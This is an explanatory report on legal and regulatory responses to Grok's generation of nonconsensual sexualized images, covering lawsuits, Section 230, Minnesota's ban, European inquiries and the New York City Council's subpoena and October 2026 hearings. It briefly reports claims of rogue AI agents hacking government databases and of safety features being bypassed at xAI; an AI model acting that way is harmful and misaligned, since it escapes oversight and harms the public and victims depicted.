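xAI made the same argument, with less success, against four people suing it in a proposed class action in San José, California. X's terms have directed users' lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI argued that three of the four had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In late September the judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

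Courts have treated these clauses inconsistently. xAI pointed to three judges in the same California district who had enforced X's clause. But in August, a court there ruled against Grok's own terms in *Skaggs v. X.ai* because of how the company had presented them to a user. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, calls the screen that presented the terms "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways." A company can fix such a screen for future users, so this objection may be less useful to plaintiffs in later cases.

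Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of court was "a form of judge shopping," since the company's headquarters in Bastrop are outside the district. KQED also notes that O'Connor, who has handled two other Musk-related suits, reported owning Tesla stock in 2023. Neither point proves bias. The more practical effect is on plaintiffs, who have to wait months and pay legal fees before a judge considers the images.

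The clause also probably does not bind people who appear in an uploaded photograph but never accepted the company's terms, because the contract is with the uploader. The fourth San José plaintiff, whose father allegedly altered pictures of her as a minor, is not alleged to use X.

### Letitia James and the January letter

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has been less prominent in this dispute than St. Clair. Other states led the letter of 23 January that she signed with 34 colleagues. The signers came from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia, by Baldocchi's count. They made four demands:

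- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM
- remove the pictures it had already made
- act against the users who had requested them
- let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content

xAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had announced its block on revealing edits nine days earlier, and the setting that X added in March partly met the fourth demand. The reporters' tests and the pictures still online in June show how far the company was from meeting the first two.

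The letter carried no penalty. James could have gone further under New York's consumer protection statute, which has long covered deceptive business practices and since February 2026 has also covered unfair and abusive ones. Because the change took effect after the surge, a case about December and January would probably have to rely on the older ban on deceptive practices. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued in November.

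### What existing law covers

Publishing intimate deepfakes has been a crime in New York since 2023. Section 245.15 of the state's Penal Law applies when someone publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent and with intent to harm that person's emotional, financial or physical welfare. The image can be digitally made or altered, but it must show exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct. The offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 364 days in jail.

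The requirement of intent makes a case against a vengeful former partner easier to prove than one against xAI. If a user asks Grok to undress a colleague and Grok posts the result, a prosecutor could try to show that the user meant to hurt her. Proving that xAI meant to hurt her would be much harder, even if the company knew that many people were making such requests.

Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue for damages and a court order. The plaintiff must show that whoever published the material knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented, but she need not show intent to harm. A disclaimer that the picture is fake is no defense. Repeated complaints to X, such as St. Clair's, make this standard easier to meet. But the section covers only material that shows nudity or sexual conduct, and it defines that material as part of an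 "audio visual work," so a defendant could argue that still pictures are not covered.

The federal Take It Down Act covers similar conduct nationwide, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The crime is publishing such images or threatening to, although Baldocchi describes the act as aimed at people who use AI to create them. Besides nudity and sexual conduct, the act's definition includes images that show semen on a person's body. St. Clair alleges that Grok made images of that kind, so some of the images of her could qualify without nudity.

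| What Grok makes from a clothed photograph | New York criminal law | New York civil law on deepfakes | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult in an ordinary bikini, posted on X | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A realistic nude of an adult, posted on X | Covered if the publisher meant to harm her | Probably covered if the publisher should have known she did not consent | Covered if someone knowingly published it and the other conditions are met |
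| A realistic nude of an adult that the user keeps private | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the user threatens to publish it |

Separate federal CSAM law covers making, possessing and sharing sexually explicit pictures of an identifiable child. For adults, the table shows large gaps for swimwear pictures, which made up much of the winter's output, and for nudes that users could generate on Grok's website and app without posting them. These gaps help explain why St. Clair's lawyers relied on product liability, which doesn't require nudity.

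The Take It Down Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing intimate images. A platform that receives a valid request from the person depicted has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and victims cannot sue for damages under the act. X clearly qualifies as a platform because it hosts users' posts. The case that Grok's separate app qualifies is weaker, since people mostly use it to make pictures for themselves.

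This duty took effect four months after the January surge, and it applies to pictures one at a time. A platform has 48 hours to take each one down. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's average of 190 sexualized images a minute, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more in that time. Most of them would have fallen outside the act's definition.

The US Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, on 13 January 2026. It would let victims of explicit deepfakes claim between $150,000 and $250,000, but Baldocchi describes it as aimed at individuals who knowingly make, distribute or solicit them. The bill needed approval from the House of Representatives to become law.

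New York State's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, would almost certainly not require the company to report another surge like the one that produced three million sexualized pictures. The act requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model that leads to someone's death, a loss of control that injures people, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. Even if severe psychological harm counted as serious injury, the pictures would not fit the listed causes.

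### Section 230 and pictures made by the platform's own model

Any claim against the company must also overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which a website is not legally the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a man posts a leaked nude photograph of his former partner on X, she can sue him but usually not X. The protection does not apply to federal criminal law, but it overrides conflicting state and local laws, so it also limits what the New York City Council can do.

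Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. The dispute over Grok therefore depends on whether xAI helped create the images or only supplied a tool.

xAI has a respectable argument that it supplied a tool. The user picks the victim, uploads her photograph and describes the change. Without the request, there would be no picture. Courts have protected services that transform what other people give them. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with search companies that had turned the false addresses of scam locksmiths into pins on a map, reasoning that the misleading information came from the scammers. Musk's insistence that the people who make the requests are to blame follows the same logic.

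Unlike a map pin, which only displays an address in another form, Grok adds content that the user never supplied. When the request is "put her in a bikini," it generates the fabric, the skin and the shape of the body. In her complaint, quoted by The Verge, St. Clair argues, "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI output that goes beyond selecting or analyzing existing content. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, also believes that it does not cover AI output, although neither his opinion nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

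Baldocchi writes that courts usually confine such claims to individual offenders because Section 230 protects platforms with generative AI. That is more accurate for hosting images than for generating them. The words "in part" favor St. Clair because she only has to show that xAI contributed to what made the picture harmful, not that it was solely responsible. A claim that X should have removed a picture sooner is weaker because it is closer to an ordinary complaint about hosting. X Corp. might also argue that xAI was the "someone else" who provided the picture, though a judge may be skeptical because the two companies have the same owner.

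Section 230 can still block a claim framed as product liability. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, Goldberg argued that a dating app was badly designed after a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on it to send strangers to his home. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Section 230 blocked those claims. However, the former boyfriend created the harmful profiles in that case, whereas Grok generates the images itself.

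The dispute over Texas could also matter here, because the federal appeals court that covers Texas has read Section 230 broadly since a 2008 case against MySpace, an early social network. That case also concerned what users did and wrote, so it does not answer the question about Grok, but it gives xAI a more favorable starting point.

### Consumer protection suits by Baltimore, Oregon and Virginia

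Three governments have made legal claims that depend less on who created each picture. Baltimore's March complaint relies on consumer protection law and accuses the companies of misleading the public about their products. Section 230 offers little help against that part of the case because a company's advertising is its own speech. The city also does not need to find every woman whose photograph Grok altered and ask whether she consented.

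The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which Menin once ran under an earlier name, enforces New York City's consumer protection law. The Council could urge the city to sue, as Baltimore did, but could not file the suit itself. A hearing is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but a lawsuit would give the city's lawyers access to internal documents and sworn testimony about the images if it survived the company's first attempts to have it dismissed.

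Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November. They allege that the company's weak safeguards were deliberate and that it deceived consumers by assuring them it had tools to stop CSAM and nonconsensual images. The states want court orders against these practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the return of illegal profits, according to The Record. The return of profits would matter if the states can show that people subscribed to make such images.

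Both attorneys general are Democrats (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026), but Republicans had also signed the January letter. The two states' harder problem is that consumer protection laws mainly cover people who buy or use a product, and many of the people in the pictures had never used Grok. The states may find it easier to prove that the company misled its customers than to obtain anything for those non-users.

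### California and the class actions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. According to Baldocchi, the letter demanded that the company remove explicit images of children and stop producing them. Such a letter is a formal warning without the force of a court order, but a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of the problem. KQED listed the investigation as still open when xAI was trying to move the San José case.

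A South Carolina woman began that case on 23 January. She had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found Grok's sexualized version the next day. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok showed in a sexualized image without consent. Three other people later joined her. One, from Ohio, found at least six altered pictures of herself within two days. Another, from New Jersey, had posted a photograph of himself shirtless and found two altered pictures.

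Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists the plaintiff's claims, which include defective design, negligence, use of her likeness, defamation and intrusion into private affairs. Defamation fits less well than the likeness claim because it requires a false statement of fact, and anyone who sees the picture below a request to undress her can tell that it is fake. The likeness claim does not depend on whether viewers were fooled.

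The size of the proposed class also makes the case harder. Before it can proceed on behalf of the whole class, a judge has to find that the members' claims have enough in common. xAI's records might identify the accounts that made the requests, but they would not show how many people Grok sexualized or which of them had agreed to it.

xAI also opposed letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms, and the judge rejected its attempt to overturn an order that allows them. The company had wanted the whole case paused for related criminal proceedings as well. Had it won on the names, anyone thinking of suing would have had to weigh the chance of compensation against a public link between their name and the pictures, which is what most of them want to avoid.

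The three Tennessee teenagers' suit concerns another company's app, not Grok. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, has a page for litigation that names xAI and Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion.

Another claim concerns Grok's training. Robins-Early reported in September that a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of that abuse. If a plaintiff could prove that xAI trained a model on such pictures, the company could not blame its customers, and the output filters it describes would be irrelevant. Such pictures could plausibly enter a training set by accident. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of image links that Stability AI had used, though that finding is not evidence about Grok. xAI has disclosed so little about its training data that the plaintiff would probably need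 the company's internal records to prove the claim.

### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota's law goes further than laws on publishing. Since 1 August 2026, the state has banned apps and websites that let users make nonconsensual sexualized images, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Fines run up to $500,000 per violation. The company that supplied the tool can therefore be liable for a nude that a user makes but never posts, a case New York's law doesn't cover.

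The company sued to stop the ban, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Trump administration's Justice Department supported the company. On 3 August, Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that the judge had asked why the company waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. Techdirt has no sympathy for such apps but considers the law too broad, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also objected to some of its wording. This concern is serious because a vague ban with large fines could lead companies to block lawful art, satire or medical pictures.

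In early September Judge Donovan Frank left the law in force while the case continues. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that he found the company had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State." In the order, Frank cited the count of 3 million sexualized images. He also accepted the state's reasoning that punishing users after the pictures have spread is not enough, which is nearly the opposite of Musk's position. The order is encouraging for other legislatures, but it does not establish that such a ban is constitutional, because Frank has yet to rule on the free speech claim.

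### Investigations in Europe and Britain

European regulators can pursue X over the pictures under platform and data protection law, without relying on product liability. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including its paid verification marks. In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a separate inquiry into whether X had misused personal data.

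Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the country's data protection office opened inquiries into both X and xAI on 3 February. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it said in February that it could not pursue images made in the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The British government announced in January that it would bring into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent, under which a user can commit a crime without posting anything.

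These inquiries quickly affected the political pressure on X, but accounts of them include no fine over the pictures. KQED still described the European regulators as investigating when it reported on the San José case. For now, the Canadian findings from June are more useful to other authorities because they set out what the companies did and could not show.

French prosecutors have taken the strongest measures. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with support from Europol, the European police agency. The search was part of a criminal investigation that began with suspected abuse of algorithms and had expanded to include sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors' office said his absence would not stop the investigation.

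## How the City Council compelled the company to testify

Musk failed to appear before French prosecutors in April, and that autumn his company ignored the New York City Council's subpoena until the Council announced that it would go to court. The Council's inquiry concerned the risks of AI in general, and the reported description of its scope does not mention images.

### The power to investigate

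The Council's power to compel testimony comes from the New York City Charter, which works as the city's constitution. Section 29 lets the Council investigate matters relating to the city's affairs or to the Council's own powers. According to American Legal Publishing's online text, any standing or special committee can require people to attend, question them under oath and demand "books, accounts, papers and other evidence relative to the inquiry." The Council's powers include passing local laws, so an inquiry into whether the city needs new laws on AI fits the section well. An inquiry into whether xAI had broken existing law would fit less easily, because other officials enforce the law.

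That passage gives committees the power without specifying who signs the subpoena. A state law, *N.Y. General City Law Section 7*, lets the chair or any other member of a council's investigating committee subpoena witnesses. But in *Frank v. Balog*, an older case about the city of Yonkers, the judge treated the General City Law as a fallback for councils that have no express procedure of their own. The judge also noted that a court had approved a subpoena issued through the chair of a New York City Council committee investigating the management of Lincoln Hospital.

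The Council has sometimes voted before issuing a subpoena. The New York Sun's *Council Subpoenas Tweed on Bullying* describes a subpoena to the education department under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, which Speaker Gifford Miller signed after a vote. It was the Council's first since 2001, when its parks committee sought documents from the parks commissioner. In 2026 Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issued the subpoena to Musk and his company, and news accounts do not mention a vote. Judges read laws that grant subpoena power strictly, so if there was no vote, a lawyer might have raised that as a technical objection.

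The education and parks departments are both city agencies. Kelner (2026), in *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities*, expected Menin to subpoena private parties "for the first time." While running for speaker, she had criticized the Council for not using the power against "bad corporate actors" (quoted in Covington's full version of the alert, 2026). In the summer she threatened the education department with a subpoena over contracts it had not handed over for months, and the Council opened an investigation of four prediction markets, including Kalshi and Polymarket. City & State considered companies more likely targets, partly because a subpoena to the mayor's administration would worsen an already tense relationship. The same article mentions a more general risk that later threats will carry less weight if the Council goes to court and loses.

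### What a court can do

The Council cannot hold an absent witness in contempt by itself. In an older case, *Herlands v. Surpless*, a state judge reasoned that a Council committee must apply to the court for an order before pursuing contempt proceedings. Otherwise, the judge argued, even the smallest village's governing body could issue subpoenas that no court could review.

Someone who receives a subpoena can obey it, ask a judge to cancel it or do nothing. When the Council subpoenaed papers from his office, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia asked a judge to cancel the subpoena. According to *Matter of LaGuardia v. Smith* (1942), the judge refused, an appeals court unanimously agreed with the judge, and the mayor then took the case to the state's highest court.

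If the witness ignores the subpoena, the Council can ask the New York Supreme Court to order compliance under Article 23 of the state's civil procedure rules. The city council of Rochester, New York, did this to obtain testimony from La'Ron Singletary, the city's former police chief. *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Petitioner's Application* (Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel, 2021) contains its lawyers' arguments. The judge decides whether the council had the authority to issue the subpoena, and the witness can argue that the questions are unrelated to a proper inquiry. If the judge sides with the council, the witness must appear, and defying the order is contempt of court.

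The direct penalties for ignoring the Council are small. Under section 2308 of the civil procedure rules, a judge can impose up to $50 in costs, and the witness also owes a penalty of up to $50 and any damages the absence caused. Other measures are more serious, at least for individuals. A judge can have a sheriff bring in a missing witness, and can jail one who attends but refuses without good reason to answer a relevant question. According to Bot Mutiny, the Council also warned the company of penalties or other punishment under city laws and regulations, but the reported warning doesn't include an amount.

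A $50 penalty is trivial for SpaceX, but a court order would have been harder to ignore, because investors might have disliked a newly listed company being in open contempt of court.

### A company based in Texas

New York courts generally treat their subpoena power as ending at the state line. An out-of-state company can still be subpoenaed if it does enough business in New York related to the inquiry and someone there can accept the subpoena on its behalf. Grok had users in New York City, and St. Clair, who lives there, had sued over its pictures, so the Council had a reasonable case that it could subpoena the company. The Council argued that AI companies' substantial presence in the city gave it an interest in how they develop and control their products, according to *Elon Musk al estrado* (Vazquez, 2026).

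Musk himself would have been harder to compel to testify. He lives in Texas, where a New York judge cannot send a sheriff, so the Council would probably have needed help from a Texas court. It avoided much of this difficulty by ordering testimony from Musk "or another representative" of the AI unit, in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, which allowed the company to comply by sending an employee.

It is uncertain how a judge would have ruled on the subpoena, because the known cases mostly concern city officials and city business, and the company agreed to testify before any reported ruling.

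### From the letters to the subpoena

Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI between 15 and 17 September, asking them to take part in a hearing and to answer by 25 September. *New York City Council subpoenas Musk's SpaceXAI over AI safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta agreed to send a member of its senior leadership, while Google and Anthropic declined. On the day of the deadline, the Council published the AI bills that the hearing would review.

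Because only Meta had committed to testify, Menin authorized subpoenas for the other four companies. The Council planned to start serving them at 9 a.m. on Monday 28 September. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic confirmed late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI still had not replied, so on Monday Menin issued the subpoena to Musk and the company.

| Company | Position at the 25 September deadline | When it agreed to testify | Witness on 5 October |
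|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Had agreed | Before the threat of a subpoena | Shane Cahill, AI policy director for legislation |
| Google | Had declined | 27 September | Alice Friend, director of AI and emerging tech policy |
| OpenAI | Had not agreed | 27 September | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
| Anthropic | Had declined | Late on 27 September | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team |
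| SpaceXAI | Had not answered | Reported on 13 October | None |

In August, Alex Camarda, an adviser at the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, had told City & State, "Even the threat of a subpoena can be more useful than the subpoena itself." The weekend's results support his remark. Three of the world's leading AI companies changed their minds within about two days, and the Council did not have to establish that it could compel any of them.

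SpaceXAI received a subpoena because it did not answer the Council, so Grok's images may have had little to do with it. The Council approached five companies and was ready to subpoena four, three of which had no comparable scandal. If SpaceXAI had agreed on Sunday night, as Anthropic did, it would have attended the first hearing as one of five companies and probably would not have had a hearing of its own. Vazquez also points out that the subpoena did not mean the Council had found that the company broke any rule.

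### The scope of the inquiry

In a letter that CNBC obtained and Stan quoted, Menin and Ejebe said they wanted to assess whether "fast-emerging risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses" called for immediate legislation to protect New Yorkers. They framed the inquiry as preparation for new laws, the purpose for which the Council's authority is strongest.

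That description does not mention image generation, Grok's pictures or sexual deepfakes. The published accounts of the September letters and the subpoena do not list them among the subjects either. This is good evidence that images were not the stated focus, but the full documents may mention them, since reporters have quoted only a small part. The Council could also have asked about the pictures under the headings it listed. A woman whose photograph Grok has altered could reasonably complain that it violated her privacy, and Baltimore had sued over the same images under consumer protection law.

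The October hearing came more than eight months after January's surge, and the Council had other reasons for holding it. Menin cited warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, along with reports that rogue AI agents had hacked government databases or tried to, according to The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026). The Council promoted the session as the first public testimony under oath from major AI companies since recent reports of incidents involving their models.

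Some journalists connected the subpoena with the images. Vazquez describes the lawsuits by Baltimore and the Tennessee teenagers as part of the context for New York's interest in examining AI developers' safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, CNBC also mentioned the growing number of lawsuits over deepfake pornography. The connection is plausible, since Menin and her staff almost certainly knew about Grok's reputation. But it comes from the reporters' background paragraphs, and neither account attributes it to the Council's letter.

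### The empty seat on 5 October

On Monday 5 October, all 51 members sat as a Committee of the Whole, a format the Council seldom uses. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) previewed a session on the risks of AI and several proposed laws. Four companies testified under oath, but SpaceXAI did not appear.

The four had sent policy directors and, in Anthropic's case, the head of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. None had sent its chief executive, so SpaceXAI could have met the standard its rivals set without having Musk testify.

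Menin pressed the four witnesses on who would be liable if an AI model caused deaths or serious financial harm, and called their answers "troubling at best." Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also testified, saying he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, as did former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who urged companies to slow the development of their leading models. Bot Mutiny's summary of the day, drawn from CNBC, includes no exchange about sexual images, although one may have taken place.

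Because SpaceXAI did not attend, nobody could ask it the same questions. Menin accused the company of directly violating the subpoena and announced that the Council intended to go to court over it.

The company gave no public explanation for its silence, and SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment. Short notice is an unlikely reason, because the company's rivals also received their letters more than two weeks before the hearing and sent witnesses. The company may have had a legal objection, but it could then have asked a judge to cancel the subpoena, as La Guardia did. Reports of the dispute do not mention such a request, although the company had been quick to go to court against St. Clair.

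The company may have expected the Council to let the matter drop, as earlier Councils often had. In 2023, under Speaker Adrienne Adams, police officials repeatedly failed to attend oversight hearings, and several members wanted to subpoena them, but the Council never did. The company could cooperate when it chose to. It had answered the Canadian privacy commissioner's questions at some length, though the commissioner found the answers inadequate.

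### The agreement to appear

On Tuesday 13 October, CNBC reported that SpaceX had agreed to testify. The hearing was set for 10 a.m. on Friday 16 October, before the Committee on Technology. Menin attributed the company's change of mind to the Council's plan to have a judge enforce the subpoena, and IBTimes UK also linked the agreement to possible court enforcement. After the company testified, Menin credited "a subpoena and the threat of continued legal action," as quoted in The Riverdale Press' *Unable to produce answers to basic questions* (2026).

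This explanation comes from one side, but the timing supports it. The company had ignored a letter, a deadline and the subpoena itself, and it agreed only once a judge might become involved. Both sides had reason to avoid a ruling. If the Council had lost, other companies would have had less to fear from its subpoenas. For SpaceX, sending one employee for a morning was a much smaller burden than losing, which would have meant testifying anyway under a court order and setting a precedent against it that other city councils could cite.

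CNBC's report on the agreement did not name the witness or establish whether the Council would drop its plan to go to court. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Committee on Technology, told CNBC that she expected answers on data privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections. She considered these answers more important because federal agencies were adopting Musk's technology; the Pentagon was already using Grok. Neither her list nor the letter's singled out images, although "safeguards" could include the filters that had failed in January. The company chose to send Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager who handles its government relations.

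## The testimony of 16 October 2026 and why the Council rejected it

SpaceXAI sent one witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who told the Council very little. When Menin asked about Grok's image controls, she offered to have colleagues look into it. When asked about Devin Kim, a former engineer who had testified about weak safety work at xAI, she said she did not know about his dismissal or his warnings. Menin and De La Rosa both condemned the testimony. Sexualized images were one of several subjects, along with weapons, staffing, privacy and AI systems that act outside human control.

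### A government affairs manager as the witness

On the morning of the hearing, *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) named Castillo Madrid as the witness. As senior manager of global government affairs, she dealt with legislators and regulators, and her job would not normally involve designing filters or assigning engineers. Three of the four companies at the first hearing had also sent policy staff, though with more senior titles.

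A company can prepare a policy employee to answer technical questions. In federal lawsuits, when one side calls a company as a witness, the company must send someone who is prepared to testify about what it knows. The Council subpoenaed Musk or another representative, but the subpoena's reported wording did not include a similar duty. Castillo Madrid could therefore truthfully answer "I don't know" to a question that an engineer at SpaceX might have answered quickly.

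The company knew what the Council wanted at least 11 days before she testified, so it had time to brief her. On 5 October Chen reported, citing a spokesperson for Menin, that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but would probably not send anyone that day.

Much of the public record of the hearing comes from a news release the Council issued the same day. The Council was a party to the dispute and chose which exchanges to publicize. The release is good evidence that some questions embarrassed the witness, but weaker evidence of her overall performance, since she may have answered other questions well.

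| Subject | What the Council asked or heard | The company's reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | Menin had made one of herself with Grok within seconds | The safety team could look into that instance |
| Kim's dismissal | xAI fired him after he raised safety concerns | The witness did not know about it |
| Explosives and biological weapons | Kim had warned that Grok could help people make them | The witness did not know about his allegations |
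| Safety staff | Three of 200 technical employees worked on safety training | None reported |
| Privacy | Details not reported | Inadequate, according to De La Rosa |
| Whistleblower protections | Details not reported | Inadequate, according to De La Rosa |
| Rogue AI | Details not reported | Inadequate, according to De La Rosa |

### Menin's picture and the "strict controls"

In the best-known exchange, Menin told Castillo Madrid that she had used Grok to make a sexualized picture of herself "within seconds," and asked how the tool's "strict controls" had allowed it. Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance." The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) takes these quotes from the Council's release. According to BKReader, Castillo Madrid did not directly address the images.

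The quotation marks around "strict controls" suggest that Menin was repeating the company's phrase, perhaps from earlier in the testimony. Neither newspaper identifies who used it first or describes the controls. BKReader describes Menin making the picture in a demonstration during the hearing, but the release's wording suggests that she had made it beforehand. In a live demonstration, other people could have seen what she typed and whether Grok refused at first.

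Castillo Madrid's answer is defensible for the one picture, because a witness who has not seen a prompt can't explain why a filter let it through, and guessing under oath would be reckless. But Menin had also asked about the controls. Reporters had been publishing similar results since January, so the company could have expected that question. A better-prepared witness could have explained which filter should have stopped the request, or argued that the company's rules allowed it. She could also have brought statistics, which the company should have been collecting by October because it had agreed in June to include them in quarterly reports to Canada's privacy commissioner.

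The picture proves that, nine months after X announced its block, Grok would still sexualize a real person for at least one user, but it gives almost no information about how often such requests succeed. A common statistical standard rules out a success rate only if that rate would make the observed result less than 5% likely. One success in one attempt therefore rules out only success rates below 5%, so Menin's result is compatible both with a filter that stops 94% of requests and with no filter at all.

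The evidence is weaker still if Menin tried more than once. A picture on the first attempt is 12 times as likely with a filter that lets 60% of requests through as with one that lets 5% through. If she made up to 20 attempts, the weak filter would almost certainly fail at least once, and the strong one would fail with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The result would then barely distinguish the two. "Within seconds" suggests that she did not need 20 attempts, but it may refer only to how long Grok took to draw the picture.

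Menin was also both the user and the person pictured, so the company could argue that an adult asked for a picture of herself and got it, and that nobody was harmed. That argument is weak if she uploaded a photograph, because X had promised in January to block revealing edits of real people whether or not they consented. It is stronger if she typed only her name, because X had promised in the same announcement to block new pictures only where the law prohibited them. Neither newspaper says which she did, or whether she used X, the website or the app.

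The word "sexualized" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a picture of someone in a swimsuit or nude. In its statement of 23 November responding to the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits, the company described protections "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people," as quoted by Silverman. Those protections failed if Menin's picture showed her nude, but if it showed her in a bikini, the company could reply that the picture was not explicit.

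The test is stronger evidence against the company's explanation of why its safeguards fail. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports that the company blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool. That fits people who spend hours looking for a prompt that works, but it doesn't easily explain how a city politician got a result 'within seconds', unless an aide had found a workaround for her in advance.

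### Devin Kim's account of safety work at xAI

On 5 October the Council had heard from former employees of other AI companies, including Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Menin had invited current and former staff of the companies to come forward, publicly or in confidence. Kim, who testified on 16 October, had worked on the systems for training and developing Grok. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) says that he joined xAI in 2024, became a manager and lost his job in September 2025.

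Kim told the Council that he had warned colleagues that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He testified that his boss dismissed safety work as useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim also alleged that the company pressed him to bypass safety features and fired him just before he was to present his concerns to management. Kang's article, which draws on the New York television station PIX11 and The Guardian, is translated from Korean, so the boss's exact words are uncertain.

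In June 2026 Kim sued SpaceX and xAI for wrongful termination in a state court in Santa Clara County, California. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, rejected his demands for safety measures and fired him. According to Kang, Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. He could therefore gain financially if his account is believed, and the account supports the cause he works for. But he was well placed to know what he described, and parts of it should be easy to check. If he was about to give a presentation, for example, there may be a calendar entry or a draft.

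xAI had some protection against weapons requests by the time of its Grok 4.1 model card, two months after Kim left. The error rates on that card are compatible with Kim's warning, because a determined user could still get through, but they do not show how Grok performed while he worked there.

Kim's most quoted claim is that only three of the company's 200 technical employees, or 1.5%, worked on AI safety training during his time there. "Safety training" here probably means teaching a model which requests to refuse. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. This makes Kim's figure more believable, but it would count for less if Kim was one of those two people.

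The number of safety specialists is more informative than their percentage. At a rival with 2,000 technical employees, 40 safety specialists would be only 2% of the total, but they could test far more than three people could. xAI released text, image and video tools in 2025, and three people could hardly have tested all of them thoroughly.

Still, the figure is a poor measure of xAI's effort on its image filters. The Washington Post describes a team responsible for major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Kim's number also apparently leaves out the workers who reviewed explicit material for Grok and the moderators at X, and he left about three months before the surge of sexualized images. Castillo Madrid could have helped her company by saying how many safety staff it had in October 2026, but reports of the hearing do not include that number.

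More safety staff might not have prevented the surge. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, told The Washington Post that sexual images spread faster and more widely than ever before because xAI had merged its editing tools into X. He called Grok "completely unlike" other services that alter images. If he is right, the main mistake was the decision to merge the tools into X, and a larger team would have helped only if it had the authority to stop or delay the launch.

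### The witness's denial and Menin's accusation

Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's termination and his allegations. If Kim had already spoken that morning, she must have meant that she had not known about them before the hearing. According to Kang, Menin told reporters after the session that she believed Castillo Madrid had lied under oath.

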